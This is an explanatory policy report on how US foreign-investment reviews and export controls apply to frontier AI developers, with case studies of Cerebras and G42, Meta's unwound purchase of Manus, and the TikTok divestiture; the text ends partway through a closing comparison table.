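# Ownership-Based and Capability-Based National Security Controls on AI Developers

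## What are the two kinds of control, and what are they meant to prevent?

Governments use two kinds of controls to keep foreign rivals from obtaining advanced artificial intelligence. Ownership-based controls depend on who owns, funds or directs a company. They include reviews of foreign takeovers, orders to sell a company, and bans on investing in certain foreign firms. Capability-based controls depend on what a chip, computing cluster or AI model can do, or on how much computing power was used to train the model. They usually work by requiring an export license. The United States uses both kinds, mostly through different departments.

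The companies at issue are frontier developers, meaning those that train some of the most capable models of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones.

### What a frontier developer holds

A frontier developer's most valuable single possession is a file of numbers called the model's weights. An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Before training, its output is close to meaningless. To train it, the developer feeds it large quantities of data while an algorithm scores the output and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and modify it.

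This account of training follows the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. The rule would have required a license to export the weights of the most advanced models anywhere in the world. Two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was abandoning the rule (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). It had formally repealed the rule by early December 2026, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). The rule's technical explanation is still sound, and so is the reason BIS gave for singling out weights: a model's basic design and supporting code are often public, and where they are secret, a rival may find it much easier to work them out than to train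 new weights.

Training also takes computing power, or compute, usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations and written as a power of ten. One chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to train a model that takes 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion, so developers link thousands of chips into clusters. The research organization RAND (2024) cited estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of chip-years and cost a reported $78 million, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. RAND put the cost of running a finished model far lower, at under half a cent for roughly 750 words of text. Those prices are old, but the gap between them explains why a thief would want the weights, which make it possible to run the model without paying to train it.

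Then there is know-how: how to clean the data, how to arrange the model, which training tricks work. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study, cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An idea can therefore stand in for chips, up to a point. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models matched leading American ones on several tests with, by public accounts, about a tenth of the compute. (DeepSeek's much-quoted figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.)

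Much of this know-how is in employees' heads, which makes it hard to guard. Participants in the workshop behind the study thought that some of the field's most important ideas were compact enough to leak through a casual conversation or an overheard phone call. A weight file can run to terabytes, which makes copying it easier to notice or block. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights give the recipient a working model at once, while a stolen method lets the recipient build several generations of models, provided they have the chips, data and engineers.

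Foreign takeover law developed around assets like factories. Weights differ from factories because someone can copy them without taking them from the developer, and this matters for both kinds of control. If a foreign company buys an American chip plant, the seller loses the machines, and a government that objects can order the buyer to sell them. Even that reversal is incomplete, because the buyer's engineers will have learned something in the meantime. After someone copies a weight file, the developer still has a working model and may not know that a second copy exists. No one can reliably recover the copy, because its holder may have made others. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that once weights are out, a malicious actor can copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models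 of its time had leaked irreversibly.

All this concerns closed-weight models, which stay on the servers of the developer or its partners. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal these open-weight models, and guarding any particular copy is pointless.

### Who runs which control

One example of an ownership-based control is President Trump's 2025 order against the Chinese company Suirui, which had bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment. The order required Suirui to give up Jupiter through a divestiture, which is a forced sale or the reversal of a completed purchase. The government objected to the buyer, and would have had no case against an American owner of the same equipment. The Justice Department later sued both companies for failing to complete the divestiture in time, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's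 *Navigating the evolving U.S. national security investment landscape* (2026).

Such orders come at the end of a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of nine senior officials chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists all eleven foreign purchases that presidents have prohibited on these grounds. The government never enforced two of the prohibitions. The targets include wind farms, a steelmaker and several semiconductor firms. None is a frontier AI developer, so anyone judging how such an order would work on one has to reason from other industries.

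Treasury also runs the outbound investment rules, which ban some American investments in certain foreign technology companies and require notice of others. These are also ownership-based controls, but they apply to investment leaving the United States rather than entering it.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a capability-based control on Anthropic. It used export controls to bar the company from letting any foreign national, including those inside the United States, use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The government acted because of what the models could do, not because of who owned Anthropic, which is an American company that nobody had tried to buy. Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026).

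Nationality did matter in that order, though, because it determined who lost access. Likewise, in most capability-based controls, the technical test that gives them their name determines which items need a license, and the recipient's location or nationality then determines who can get one.

Treasury is formally responsible for owners and investors, and Commerce for chips, weights and access, but their work overlaps a good deal. Commerce has a seat on CFIUS. Some foreign investors must notify CFIUS in advance if the American business makes export-controlled technology, so Commerce's control list helps determine the reach of Treasury's reviews. Commerce's chip rules also take ownership into account. Since October 2023, they have covered companies anywhere in the world if they or their ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) are headquartered in Macau or in Country Group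 D:5, the set of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

Two recent rules further blur the distinction between the two kinds of control. In September 2025 BIS added an ownership test to its export controls with the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on listed foreign companies to any firm that they own by half or more. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for data centers that provide significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or the D:5 countries. Although BIS is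 part of the Commerce Department, its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council.

### From foreign takeovers to chips

The ownership-based controls began with CFIUS, which President Ford created by executive order in 1975. For more than a decade it could only monitor investment trends, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988, largely out of concern about Japanese companies buying American defense suppliers. In 2007 it established CFIUS itself in statute, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy operations at six American ports. By the late 2010s the concern was China, and a defense law of August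 2018 contained two reforms. One extended CFIUS reviews to minority stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The other, the Export Control Reform Act, now gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) its main powers. BIS used those powers in October 2022 to require licenses for sending advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Its stated aim was to stop foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI and weapons modeling. With that rule the government moved from screening the buyers of American companies to restricting what foreign developers could build with American technology, regardless of who owned those developers.

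### Six routes to a frontier model

A foreign power may want its own frontier model, or it may want influence over a model that other people depend on. Influence can require much less, such as a vote, a contract or control of a building. The six routes below cover both aims, and one government can use several at once.

1. A stake or a board seat in the developer. An investor with enough shares can direct the company outright. A smaller holding can still bring a vote on major decisions or a view of technical plans, and this is why Congress in 2018 extended reviews to some investments that fall short of control.

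2. Money and expertise flowing to a rival developer. Here the foreign power leaves the American company alone and builds up a competitor, with American capital and with the advice, contacts and recruits that tend to come with it. Since January 2025 the outbound rules have covered certain investments in AI, semiconductor and quantum companies with ties to China. Other governments guard against the same thing. China blocked the purchase of Manus, an AI startup, by Meta, the American owner of Facebook, a case that A&O Shearman read as a sign that security review of technology deals now runs in both directions.

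3. Chips or rented compute. A developer with enough computing power can train its own model. It can buy chips openly or through intermediaries, and in 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to credible reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed. It can also rent. A customer who logs in to a data center in a third country gets the use of the chips without importing any.

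4. Theft of weights, or imitation through outputs. Theft delivers the whole model. Imitation goes by the name of distillation, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as training a "student" model to copy the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities, and its developer never touches the teacher's weights. It needs a way to put questions to the model, which an ordinary customer account may supply, and enough compute to train on the answers.

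5. Foreign-made models adopted at home. In this case nothing leaves the country. American companies and agencies build on a model whose foreign developer chose the training data and decided what the model would refuse to do. Open-weight models make this easy, because they are free to download and good enough to be tempting: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them only several months behind the best closed ones. A user who holds the weights can retrain the model, which loosens the maker's grip on it. But nobody can recall a model after release, and users can strip out its built-in safeguards, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses.

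6. Domestic models hosted on foreign-owned infrastructure. American developers may need to build large clusters abroad and store their models there in order to serve foreign customers well. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this in 2025, while warning that keeping a model outside the United States adds some risk of theft even when the host is an ally with strong export controls and the customer has passed a check. Theft is only part of the concern. The owner of a data center controls the doors, the machines and the power supply, and a developer that has come to rely on the site may find it hard to refuse that owner a favor. The question is a live one in the Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates gained easier treatment under US export rules in July 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier.

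## What can the United States do about a foreign stake in an AI developer?

CFIUS can attach conditions to a foreign stake in an American AI developer, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. Both powers apply only to deals within CFIUS's jurisdiction, which covers nearly all foreign takeovers. Whether it covers a smaller stake depends on what rights the investor gets and what the developer makes. Export control lists largely determine which products count.

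### Which deals CFIUS can reach

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business, whatever the business does. The regulations define control as the power to decide important company matters, such as selling its main assets or replacing its senior officers. An investor can have that power with well under half the shares, for instance if nobody else holds a large block. CFIUS could clearly review a foreign bid for OpenAI or Anthropic.

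Stakes that fall short of control are harder. CFIUS can review them only if the company works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The stake must also bring the investor at least one of these rights:

- access to technical information that the company does not publish;
- a board seat, an observer's chair at board meetings, or the right to nominate someone to the board;
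- a say in decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, beyond simply voting shares.

CFIUS generally cannot review a foreign fund's billion-dollar investment in a developer if the fund gets none of these rights. It also generally cannot review ordinary sales contracts or most loans. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from parts of the law. The Congressional Research Service says some members of Congress also worry that the current law may not cover Chinese investments in new operations and emerging technologies.

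Most filings are voluntary, with two main exceptions, both for companies of the three sensitive kinds. An investor must file if a foreign government holds a substantial interest in the investor and the investor is buying a substantial interest in the company. The regulations set those thresholds at 49 percent of the votes in the investor and 25 percent of the votes in the company. In most cases, an investor must also file if the company makes a critical technology that it would need a US license to export to that investor.

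Many investors file voluntarily because clearance brings a "safe harbor", which means CFIUS will not reopen the deal unless someone misled it or broke a condition. If nobody files, CFIUS can review the deal at any time.

### How a review runs

The parties can submit a short declaration or a full notice. CFIUS must answer a declaration within 30 days, but it may answer by requesting a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review. If concerns remain, CFIUS opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. After that, the president has 15 days to decide.

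The formal maximum for a case is 120 days, but companies often withdraw and refile, which restarts the clock. The clock also stops when government funding lapses. Three lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 stopped it for more than 120 days in total.

When CFIUS reviews a foreign investment, it weighs threat, vulnerability and consequence. The threat is the investor's intent and ability to do harm, which the Director of National Intelligence analyzes. The vulnerability is whatever leaves the American business open to that harm, and the consequence is the damage to national security if the harm occurs. Suppose a fund with close ties to a rival government wants a board seat at a frontier developer. The ties are the threat, and the vulnerability might be that directors see training plans and can press managers to open up access to the weights. The consequence could be a rival state running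 its own copy of the model. If the same fund sought a seat at a company that only resells other firms' models, the threat would be identical, but the vulnerability and consequence would be much lower.

CFIUS can also consider more than the deal under review. A 2022 executive order directs it to consider investment trends across an industry, and the committee's own list of concerns includes investors who make several purchases in one sector. A series of small AI stakes could count against an investor even if none of them would alone.

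If CFIUS finds a risk, it usually tries to negotiate a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions that lets the deal go ahead. Its annual report for 2025 lists terms that would suit an AI developer well: limits on sharing trade secrets, separate computer networks, facilities only in the United States, government-approved security officers, and restrictions on contact between the company and its investor. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. The responsible agencies made 40 site visits that year and also rely on outside auditors and on companies reporting their own violations.

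That kind of monitoring is better suited to violations the government can detect and respond to, such as a company breaking its promise to keep supplying the Pentagon. An audit cannot undo the copying of a weight file, so the useful conditions for a frontier developer are those that prevent the investor's people from accessing the weights.

When no conditions would be enough to protect national security, CFIUS can refer the case to the president. To block a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might threaten national security, and must also find that no other law gives adequate power to deal with the threat. A block can later be reversed. President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, but President Trump reopened the review and reversed the order. The deal went ahead under an agreement that gives the government some rights in the company.

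### What CFIUS did in 2025

CFIUS handled 347 filings on covered deals in 2025.

| Filings in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarations | 140 |
| Declarations cleared | 92 |
| Declarations that led to a request for a full notice | 36 |
| Notices | 207 |
| Notices that went to investigation | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61 |
| Notices withdrawn and then refiled | 51 |
| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
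| Notices that ended in a presidential prohibition | 2 |

Companies abandon more deals under CFIUS review than presidents block by order. In 2025, companies abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could find no workable conditions or because they refused the ones it proposed. They dropped three more for commercial reasons. In most withdrawals, though, CFIUS had told the companies that the deal posed a risk, and they withdrew to get more time to consider the committee's terms. CFIUS imposed or agreed conditions of some kind, including temporary ones, on 25 notices, or 12 percent.

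The refilings also distort the figures by country. Chinese investors filed 33 notices, more than investors from any other country, but Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada lead when each deal is counted only once.

Nobody outside the government can tell how many of these deals involved AI, because the annual report sorts companies by standard industry codes and there is no code for AI. A model developer might appear under software publishing (20 notices), computer systems design (20) or scientific research services (12), alongside companies that have nothing to do with AI. The closest figure is the 166 filings, counting repeats, that involved companies with critical technology. In 2025 Treasury set up an in-house office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to help examine investments, so the reviewers may know more about the technology than is apparent from their statistics.

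CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody filed, using tips, press reports, commercial databases and classified reporting. In 2025 it found thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. These figures could mean that almost all of the rest were harmless, or that CFIUS had too few people to check them. A funding round is also hard to judge from outside when it includes a dozen venture funds, each with undisclosed backers.

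### How export lists decide which small stakes count

The CFIUS regulations define "critical technology" mostly by reference to other federal controls, rather than leaving CFIUS to judge each company. The definition covers items on the State Department's munitions list, certain nuclear items, and dangerous pathogens and toxins. Among items that the Commerce Department controls, it covers entries on the Commerce Control List that are restricted under international agreements or for certain other reasons, including regional stability, as well as "emerging and foundational technologies" controlled under the 2018 export law. CFIUS explains that the export rules were the most reliable and accurate way to identify critical technologies.

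So when BIS adds an item to its list for one of those reasons, CFIUS gains power over small stakes in the companies that make it, with no change to CFIUS's own rules. CFIUS can lose that power when BIS removes the item.

This happened with model weights. The 2025 diffusion rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the Commerce Control List for reasons of regional stability, which is one of the reasons that count. A company that developed such a model was therefore making a critical technology. Since the rule required a license for every destination, almost any foreign investor who wanted a board seat or technical access would have had to file. The repeal of the rule removed the entry. Nothing else in the CFIUS definition mentions AI models or what they can do, so weights no longer count as a critical technology in their own right. (In the long gap between BIS abandoning the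 rule and formally repealing it, weights were in an odd position. The definition asks whether an item is on the list, and is silent on whether BIS enforces the entry.)

The gap is probably smaller in practice than it sounds. Takeovers are unaffected. A developer that designs its own advanced chips still makes a critical technology, and one that writes controlled encryption software may too, although the rules exempt many encryption cases from mandatory filing. A company with millions of users may qualify because of the personal data it holds. The gap is widest for a young company with a strong model, rented chips and few users, which is also the kind of company where an early investor is likely to get a board seat.

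Removing weights from the export control list makes it harder for CFIUS to reach a small stake, but strengthens its case for acting on the stakes it can still reach. CFIUS can clear a deal if another law already addresses the risk, and the president can block one only if no other law is adequate. When weights needed an export license, an investor could have argued that the license requirement already protected the weights, so blocking the stake was unnecessary. That argument is now much weaker.

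BIS could restore the link by listing weights again or designating them an emerging technology. Imposing a license requirement on one company by letter would probably not be enough, because the definition refers to listed items. The Congressional Research Service includes Commerce's influence on CFIUS reviews among the open questions for Congress. That influence deserves more attention than it gets, because officials who decide whether a model needs an export license also decide, perhaps unintentionally, who can take a board seat without telling the government.

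### Cerebras and its largest customer

The law requires CFIUS to keep its cases confidential. The best-documented recent case of a minority stake in an AI company, that of Cerebras Systems, is public mainly because the company wanted to sell shares on the stock market and had to disclose its risks. Cerebras, based in California, makes an AI chip the size of an entire silicon wafer and trains some models with and for its customers. It is not a frontier developer, though OpenAI has agreed to buy computing capacity from it in a deal worth more than $20 billion.

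The foreign investor was G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reports that a G42 affiliate bought 1 percent of Cerebras for $40 million in 2021. In 2024 G42 agreed to buy about $335 million more in shares. By then it mattered far more as a customer than as an owner. It provided 83 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2023, according to the financial news site The Deep Dive, and about 87 percent in the first half of 2024, according to the technology site TensorFeed.

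The companies voluntarily notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares. They then amended the notice so that G42 would get only nonvoting shares, argued that CFIUS therefore did not need to review the deal, and asked to withdraw the notice.

Nonvoting shares make control less likely, and they do not count toward the 25 percent threshold for government-backed investors. But the test for small stakes also applies to board rights, technical information and a say in decisions, any of which an investor can obtain without a vote. Nonvoting shares therefore keep a stake outside review only if the investment brings none of these. The test covers only what the investment itself gives the investor. A customer that already gets technical information through its supply contracts may gain nothing further from the shares, and so may avoid review when a new investor seeking the same information would not.

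Accounts differ on how the review ended. In some, CFIUS cleared the sale. EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* uses the word "cleared" in its headline but reports, citing the company's prospectus, that the switch to nonvoting shares had made clearance unnecessary. Both versions may describe the same event, since companies need CFIUS's approval to withdraw a notice it has accepted, and a company might reasonably call that approval clearance. This explanation is a guess, and the formal outcome remains uncertain.

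Cerebras's accounts suggest that G42 never bought the shares. Cerebras's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records a liability for a commitment to sell shares at a future date, which Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* identifies as the commitment to G42. The liability grew by $401.3 million in 2024, as happens when shares promised at a fixed price rise in value. It disappeared in the second quarter of 2025, producing a one-time gain of $363.3 million.

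Cerebras raised $85 million from selling preferred shares in 2024, all of it from one funding round, according to its filing. In 2025 it raised $1.1 billion, all from a different round, so neither year's total includes a $335 million payment from G42.

Cerebras's listing took much longer than planned. The company first filed to go public in September 2024, withdrew the filing in October 2025 and filed again in April 2026 (Renaissance Capital, 2026). Semafor, citing Reuters, attributed the delay to the company's ties with G42. Semafor also reported in December 2025 that G42 no longer appeared among Cerebras's investors.

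G42 did not fully exit, because in the same month Cerebras gave it a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price, for about 1.9 million nonvoting shares at one cent each. Cerebras issued a second warrant for about 1.7 million more in April 2026. By the end of that month G42 had used both in full, for roughly $35,000. Cerebras went public on May 14 at $185 a share, as Bloomberg Government's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026) reported. At that price G42's new shares were worth about $650 million, if it still held them all.

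The company's dependence on Abu Dhabi hardly changed either. G42's share of revenue fell from 85 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, but Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, supplied another 62 percent, bringing their combined share to 86 percent. Accounting rules treat the university as a related party of G42. Customers had also been paying far in advance. Their deposits rose by $640.3 million in 2024, more than twice that year's revenue and nearly twice the value of the stake that CFIUS had been asked to examine.

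A customer that large may have influence without a vote. For example, Cerebras's contract with OpenAI restricts Cerebras from selling certain products and services to named competitors. The contract came with a $1 billion loan, which Cerebras may have to repay immediately if the contract ends for almost any reason other than OpenAI's breach. OpenAI is American, so CFIUS has no role. But a foreign customer could negotiate similar terms, and if it held no shares, or only nonvoting ones, CFIUS would have no clear way to review them.

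Neither CFIUS review nor export licensing examines the influence that revenue gives a customer over a supplier's decisions, such as whom it serves first or which products it develops. This gap is easy to overstate, though. Once CFIUS has jurisdiction over a deal, it can consider the whole relationship between investor and company, including sales. The government can separately use export licenses to control advanced chips that leave the country. The customer also depends on the supplier, because it cannot easily switch after building its plans around that supplier's unusual chips.

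A rule could keep a nonvoting stake under CFIUS's jurisdiction when the investor also provides most of the company's revenue. This would have covered G42 in 2024. It would do much less about Gulf funds' stakes in frontier developers, because those developers have many other sources of income. A broader rule giving CFIUS power over every large foreign customer would be a poor remedy, because it would turn ordinary exports into security cases.

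### Should some investors get through faster?

Treasury wants to speed up reviews for investors it already knows. In 2025 it started a Known Investor pilot, which collects detailed information from foreign investors before they have a deal to file. The pilot carries out the president's instruction to create a "fast track" for investment from allies and partners. In 2026 Treasury proposed a full Known Investor Program, which may simplify filing for certain investors who come before CFIUS often.

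There is a good case for letting repeat investors explain their ownership and management to CFIUS once. A pension fund or sovereign wealth fund that files several times a year has to repeat the explanation in each filing, and CFIUS has to read it again. Doing this once would save work on both sides and free CFIUS staff for harder cases, including unfiled deals, which CFIUS ranks among the most complex it handles. Frontier developers also need a great deal of capital, and an investor who might wait months for an answer may offer worse terms or go elsewhere.

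However, most investors do not wait that long now. CFIUS says it cleared 67 percent of deals in 2025 within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days lost to funding lapses. (That must be a share of deals rather than filings, since at most 182 of the 347 filings could have ended that quickly.) Many of the slower cases took longer because CFIUS found a risk and the parties needed time to negotiate, and knowing the investor better would shorten only part of that work.

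The larger objection is that an investor's record mainly helps assess the threat it poses, while vulnerability and consequence depend on the company it is buying into. A fund's ten uneventful purchases of warehouses and power plants reveal little about how it would behave with a seat on a frontier developer's board. Investors also change as they take on new partners and their governments adopt new policies. Once CFIUS clears a deal, the safe harbor limits its ability to revisit the decision if its information about the investor turns out to be out of date.

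CFIUS has been wary of taking investors on trust. It can waive the filing requirement for a government-backed investor that has cooperated in the past and shows that its government does not direct its investments, but it granted no such waivers in 2025.

If "known" investor status means only that CFIUS has an investor's up-to-date ownership records on file, the program should pose little security risk and save some time. If it comes to mean less scrutiny of the deal itself, the program should exclude investments in frontier developers, because an investor who gains access to weights or training methods could do harm by misusing that access just once.

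## What does a forced sale take out of foreign hands?

A forced sale takes away a foreign owner's votes, board seats, share of profits and legal right to give a company's managers orders. It does much less to remove code, weights or know-how that the owner has already copied or learned. In two recent cases, technology had moved in opposite directions between owner and company. China made the American company Meta give up Manus, an AI startup whose founders had begun their work in China. The United States made the Chinese company ByteDance give up most of TikTok's American business, which ran on software that ByteDance had developed in China. Neither Manus nor TikTok is a frontier developer, but most of their value is in software, data and staff, as a frontier developer's would be.

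### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Its founders, Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao, released the agent in March 2025. That summer they moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed the Chinese operation, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

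Meta bought Manus at the end of December 2025. Press reports put the price at about $2 billion, though neither side disclosed it. The sellers included the Chinese technology group Tencent, the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG, and the American venture firm Benchmark, which had been the largest shareholder. Fortune (2025) reported that a Meta spokesperson promised there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would stop operating in China. That promise presumably addressed American concerns about Chinese ownership, but not China's concerns about American ownership.

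The buyer was American and the seller Singaporean, so it was unclear whether China had any say. But China's investment review rules, in force since 2021, cover both direct and indirect foreign investment. Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that regulators give more weight to where a company's technology, staff and data come from than to where its holding company is registered. Zhou adds that the rules define control broadly enough to include material influence over a company's technology.

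In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would check the purchase against several sets of rules, including those on technology exports and data transfers. The Next Web's *Meta has cut Manus off from its internal systems* (2026) reports that in March the authorities summoned Xiao and Ji to Beijing for questioning and restricted them from leaving the country. Other accounts say officials advised them to stay but did not formally ban them from leaving, and the ministry said in April that it was not aware of the matter. If the reports are right, Beijing still had power over two of the founders despite the company's registration in Singapore.

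On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. According to O'Melveny, the order was a single sentence without reasons, and the first to unwind a completed deal under the 2021 rules. It referred to the Manus "project" without naming a company, which O'Melveny interprets as a way to reach the Chinese business behind the Singaporean one. The Next Web reported that regulators had found violations of technology export rules, but the published order does not say so. Zhou thinks it likely that officials feared losing AI agent technology, data and skilled staff to an American rival, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt at evasion.

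Chinese officials had also considered export controls and data rules. O'Melveny points out that neither would have let them address Manus's ownership or unwind the purchase. Capability-based controls might have kept the technology from leaving China, but Beijing needed an ownership-based control to get the company back afterward.

The acquisition was awkward to reverse because Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and the investors had been paid, as Fortune (2026) noted after the order. The technical separation began about five weeks later, at the start of June, when Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus tools on internal projects, according to Fan and Griffin (2026), in *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. Meta told staff in an internal memo to move existing Manus projects onto its own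 systems. By then Meta had owned Manus for five months, and Manus staff had moved into Meta's offices in Singapore.

The founders looked into raising about $1 billion for a buyback, possibly adding their own money. One plan would have turned Manus into a Chinese joint venture and then listed it in Hong Kong. In the end, earlier investors including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG bought the company back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark did not take part, and Tencent acquired its former stake and became the largest shareholder.

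Caixin's account of the ownership comes from one unnamed person close to Manus. Nikkei Asia also reported that Tencent would be the largest shareholder. But according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*, Manus gave few details of its ownership when it announced the separation. The size of Tencent's stake is uncertain. In July the Financial Times expected it to be a minority holding, with Manus still run from Singapore, according to Entrepreneur's *Tencent Eyes Largest Individual Stake in Manus*. On September 1, Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations under its founders.

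So China's order did not restore the company to its earlier state. Its largest shareholder was American before the sale to Meta and is now reportedly Chinese. The business has also grown. *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026), an article on the news site 凤凰网 relaying a Chinese newspaper report, says annual recurring revenue rose from about $100 million when Meta bought the company to between $400 million and $500 million by June 2026. Part of that growth came from the support of Meta's advertising system. The new owners still paid only about what Meta had paid, which suggests that a seller has little bargaining power when a government has ordered the sale.

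### TikTok

The American effort to separate TikTok from ByteDance took more than five years. ByteDance had bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. In August 2020, after a CFIUS review, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's American business. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and the government put the case on hold while the two sides negotiated security terms instead.

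Under ByteDance's proposal, the American software company Oracle would have stored American users' data and inspected TikTok's source code. The government decided that it could not police the arrangement. It later told the courts that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years.

Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed in April 2024. The law bars app stores and hosting services from distributing or maintaining a covered app in the United States, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. It covers ByteDance and TikTok by name, and it lets the president add other apps controlled by a "foreign adversary", defined as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

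A company counts as adversary-controlled if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it is based in one of those countries or organized under its laws;
- people or companies from those countries own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly;
- it is subject to the direction or control of such an owner or company.

An app can avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", which requires more than a change of shareholders. The president must find that the sale would end the adversary's control and rule out any operational relationship between the American business and its former affiliates under adversary control, including cooperation in running the recommendation algorithm and any agreement to share data. Congress evidently saw that ByteDance could otherwise sell its shares and still run TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

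TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, decided on January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as applied to TikTok. The Court relied on the risk that China could obtain sensitive data about TikTok's 170 million American users. It did not decide whether the government's other concern, that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, would have justified the law on its own. The Court noted that ByteDance owned the algorithm, which it developed and maintained in China, and that Chinese law could oblige ByteDance to assist intelligence work. It accepted a reasonable inference about future risk, backed by substantial evidence, without requiring the government to prove that China had already used that power against American users.

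The deadline was January 19, 2025. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced, with binding agreements in place. President Trump took office the day after the deadline and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He delayed enforcement again in April, June and September, although no sale met the law's conditions for an extension. On September 25 he declared a proposed joint venture to be a qualified divestiture and gave the parties another 120 days to complete it.

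The companies completed the TikTok deal on January 22, 2026, 21 months after the law requiring a sale was signed. According to their announcement, Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each hold 15 percent of the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the legal limit. Other investors hold the remaining 35.1 percent, and some of them are affiliates of firms that already owned part of ByteDance. Americans hold a majority of the seven board seats.

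The joint venture is responsible for American users' data, content moderation and the recommendation algorithm. But entities belonging to the global TikTok company still handle advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States, and the links between the American app and the rest of the world.

The algorithm was the hardest part to separate. China had added this kind of recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports in August 2020, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to transfer it. When the two governments announced the outline of a deal in September 2025, a Chinese official said it included a license for the algorithm. Under its ownership-based control, the United States could force ByteDance to sell shares, but China's capability-based control still let Beijing block the transfer of the algorithm.

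The joint venture says it will retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's American cloud. A recommendation system consists of code, which determines what information it considers and how, and weights, which it learns from people's viewing habits. Retraining from scratch would replace the weights, along with any bias ByteDance might have trained into them. It would leave the code in place, so anything hidden there would survive unless reviewers found it.

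The law bars "any cooperation" with ByteDance in operating the algorithm. The joint venture could arguably comply by licensing a single copy and then running and improving it by itself, but a license under which ByteDance kept sending improvements would be hard to reconcile with the ban. The license's terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how independent the American version is.

### What the two sales could undo

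| | Manus | TikTok in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Former owner's stake | Meta sold it, according to press reports | ByteDance kept 19.9 percent |
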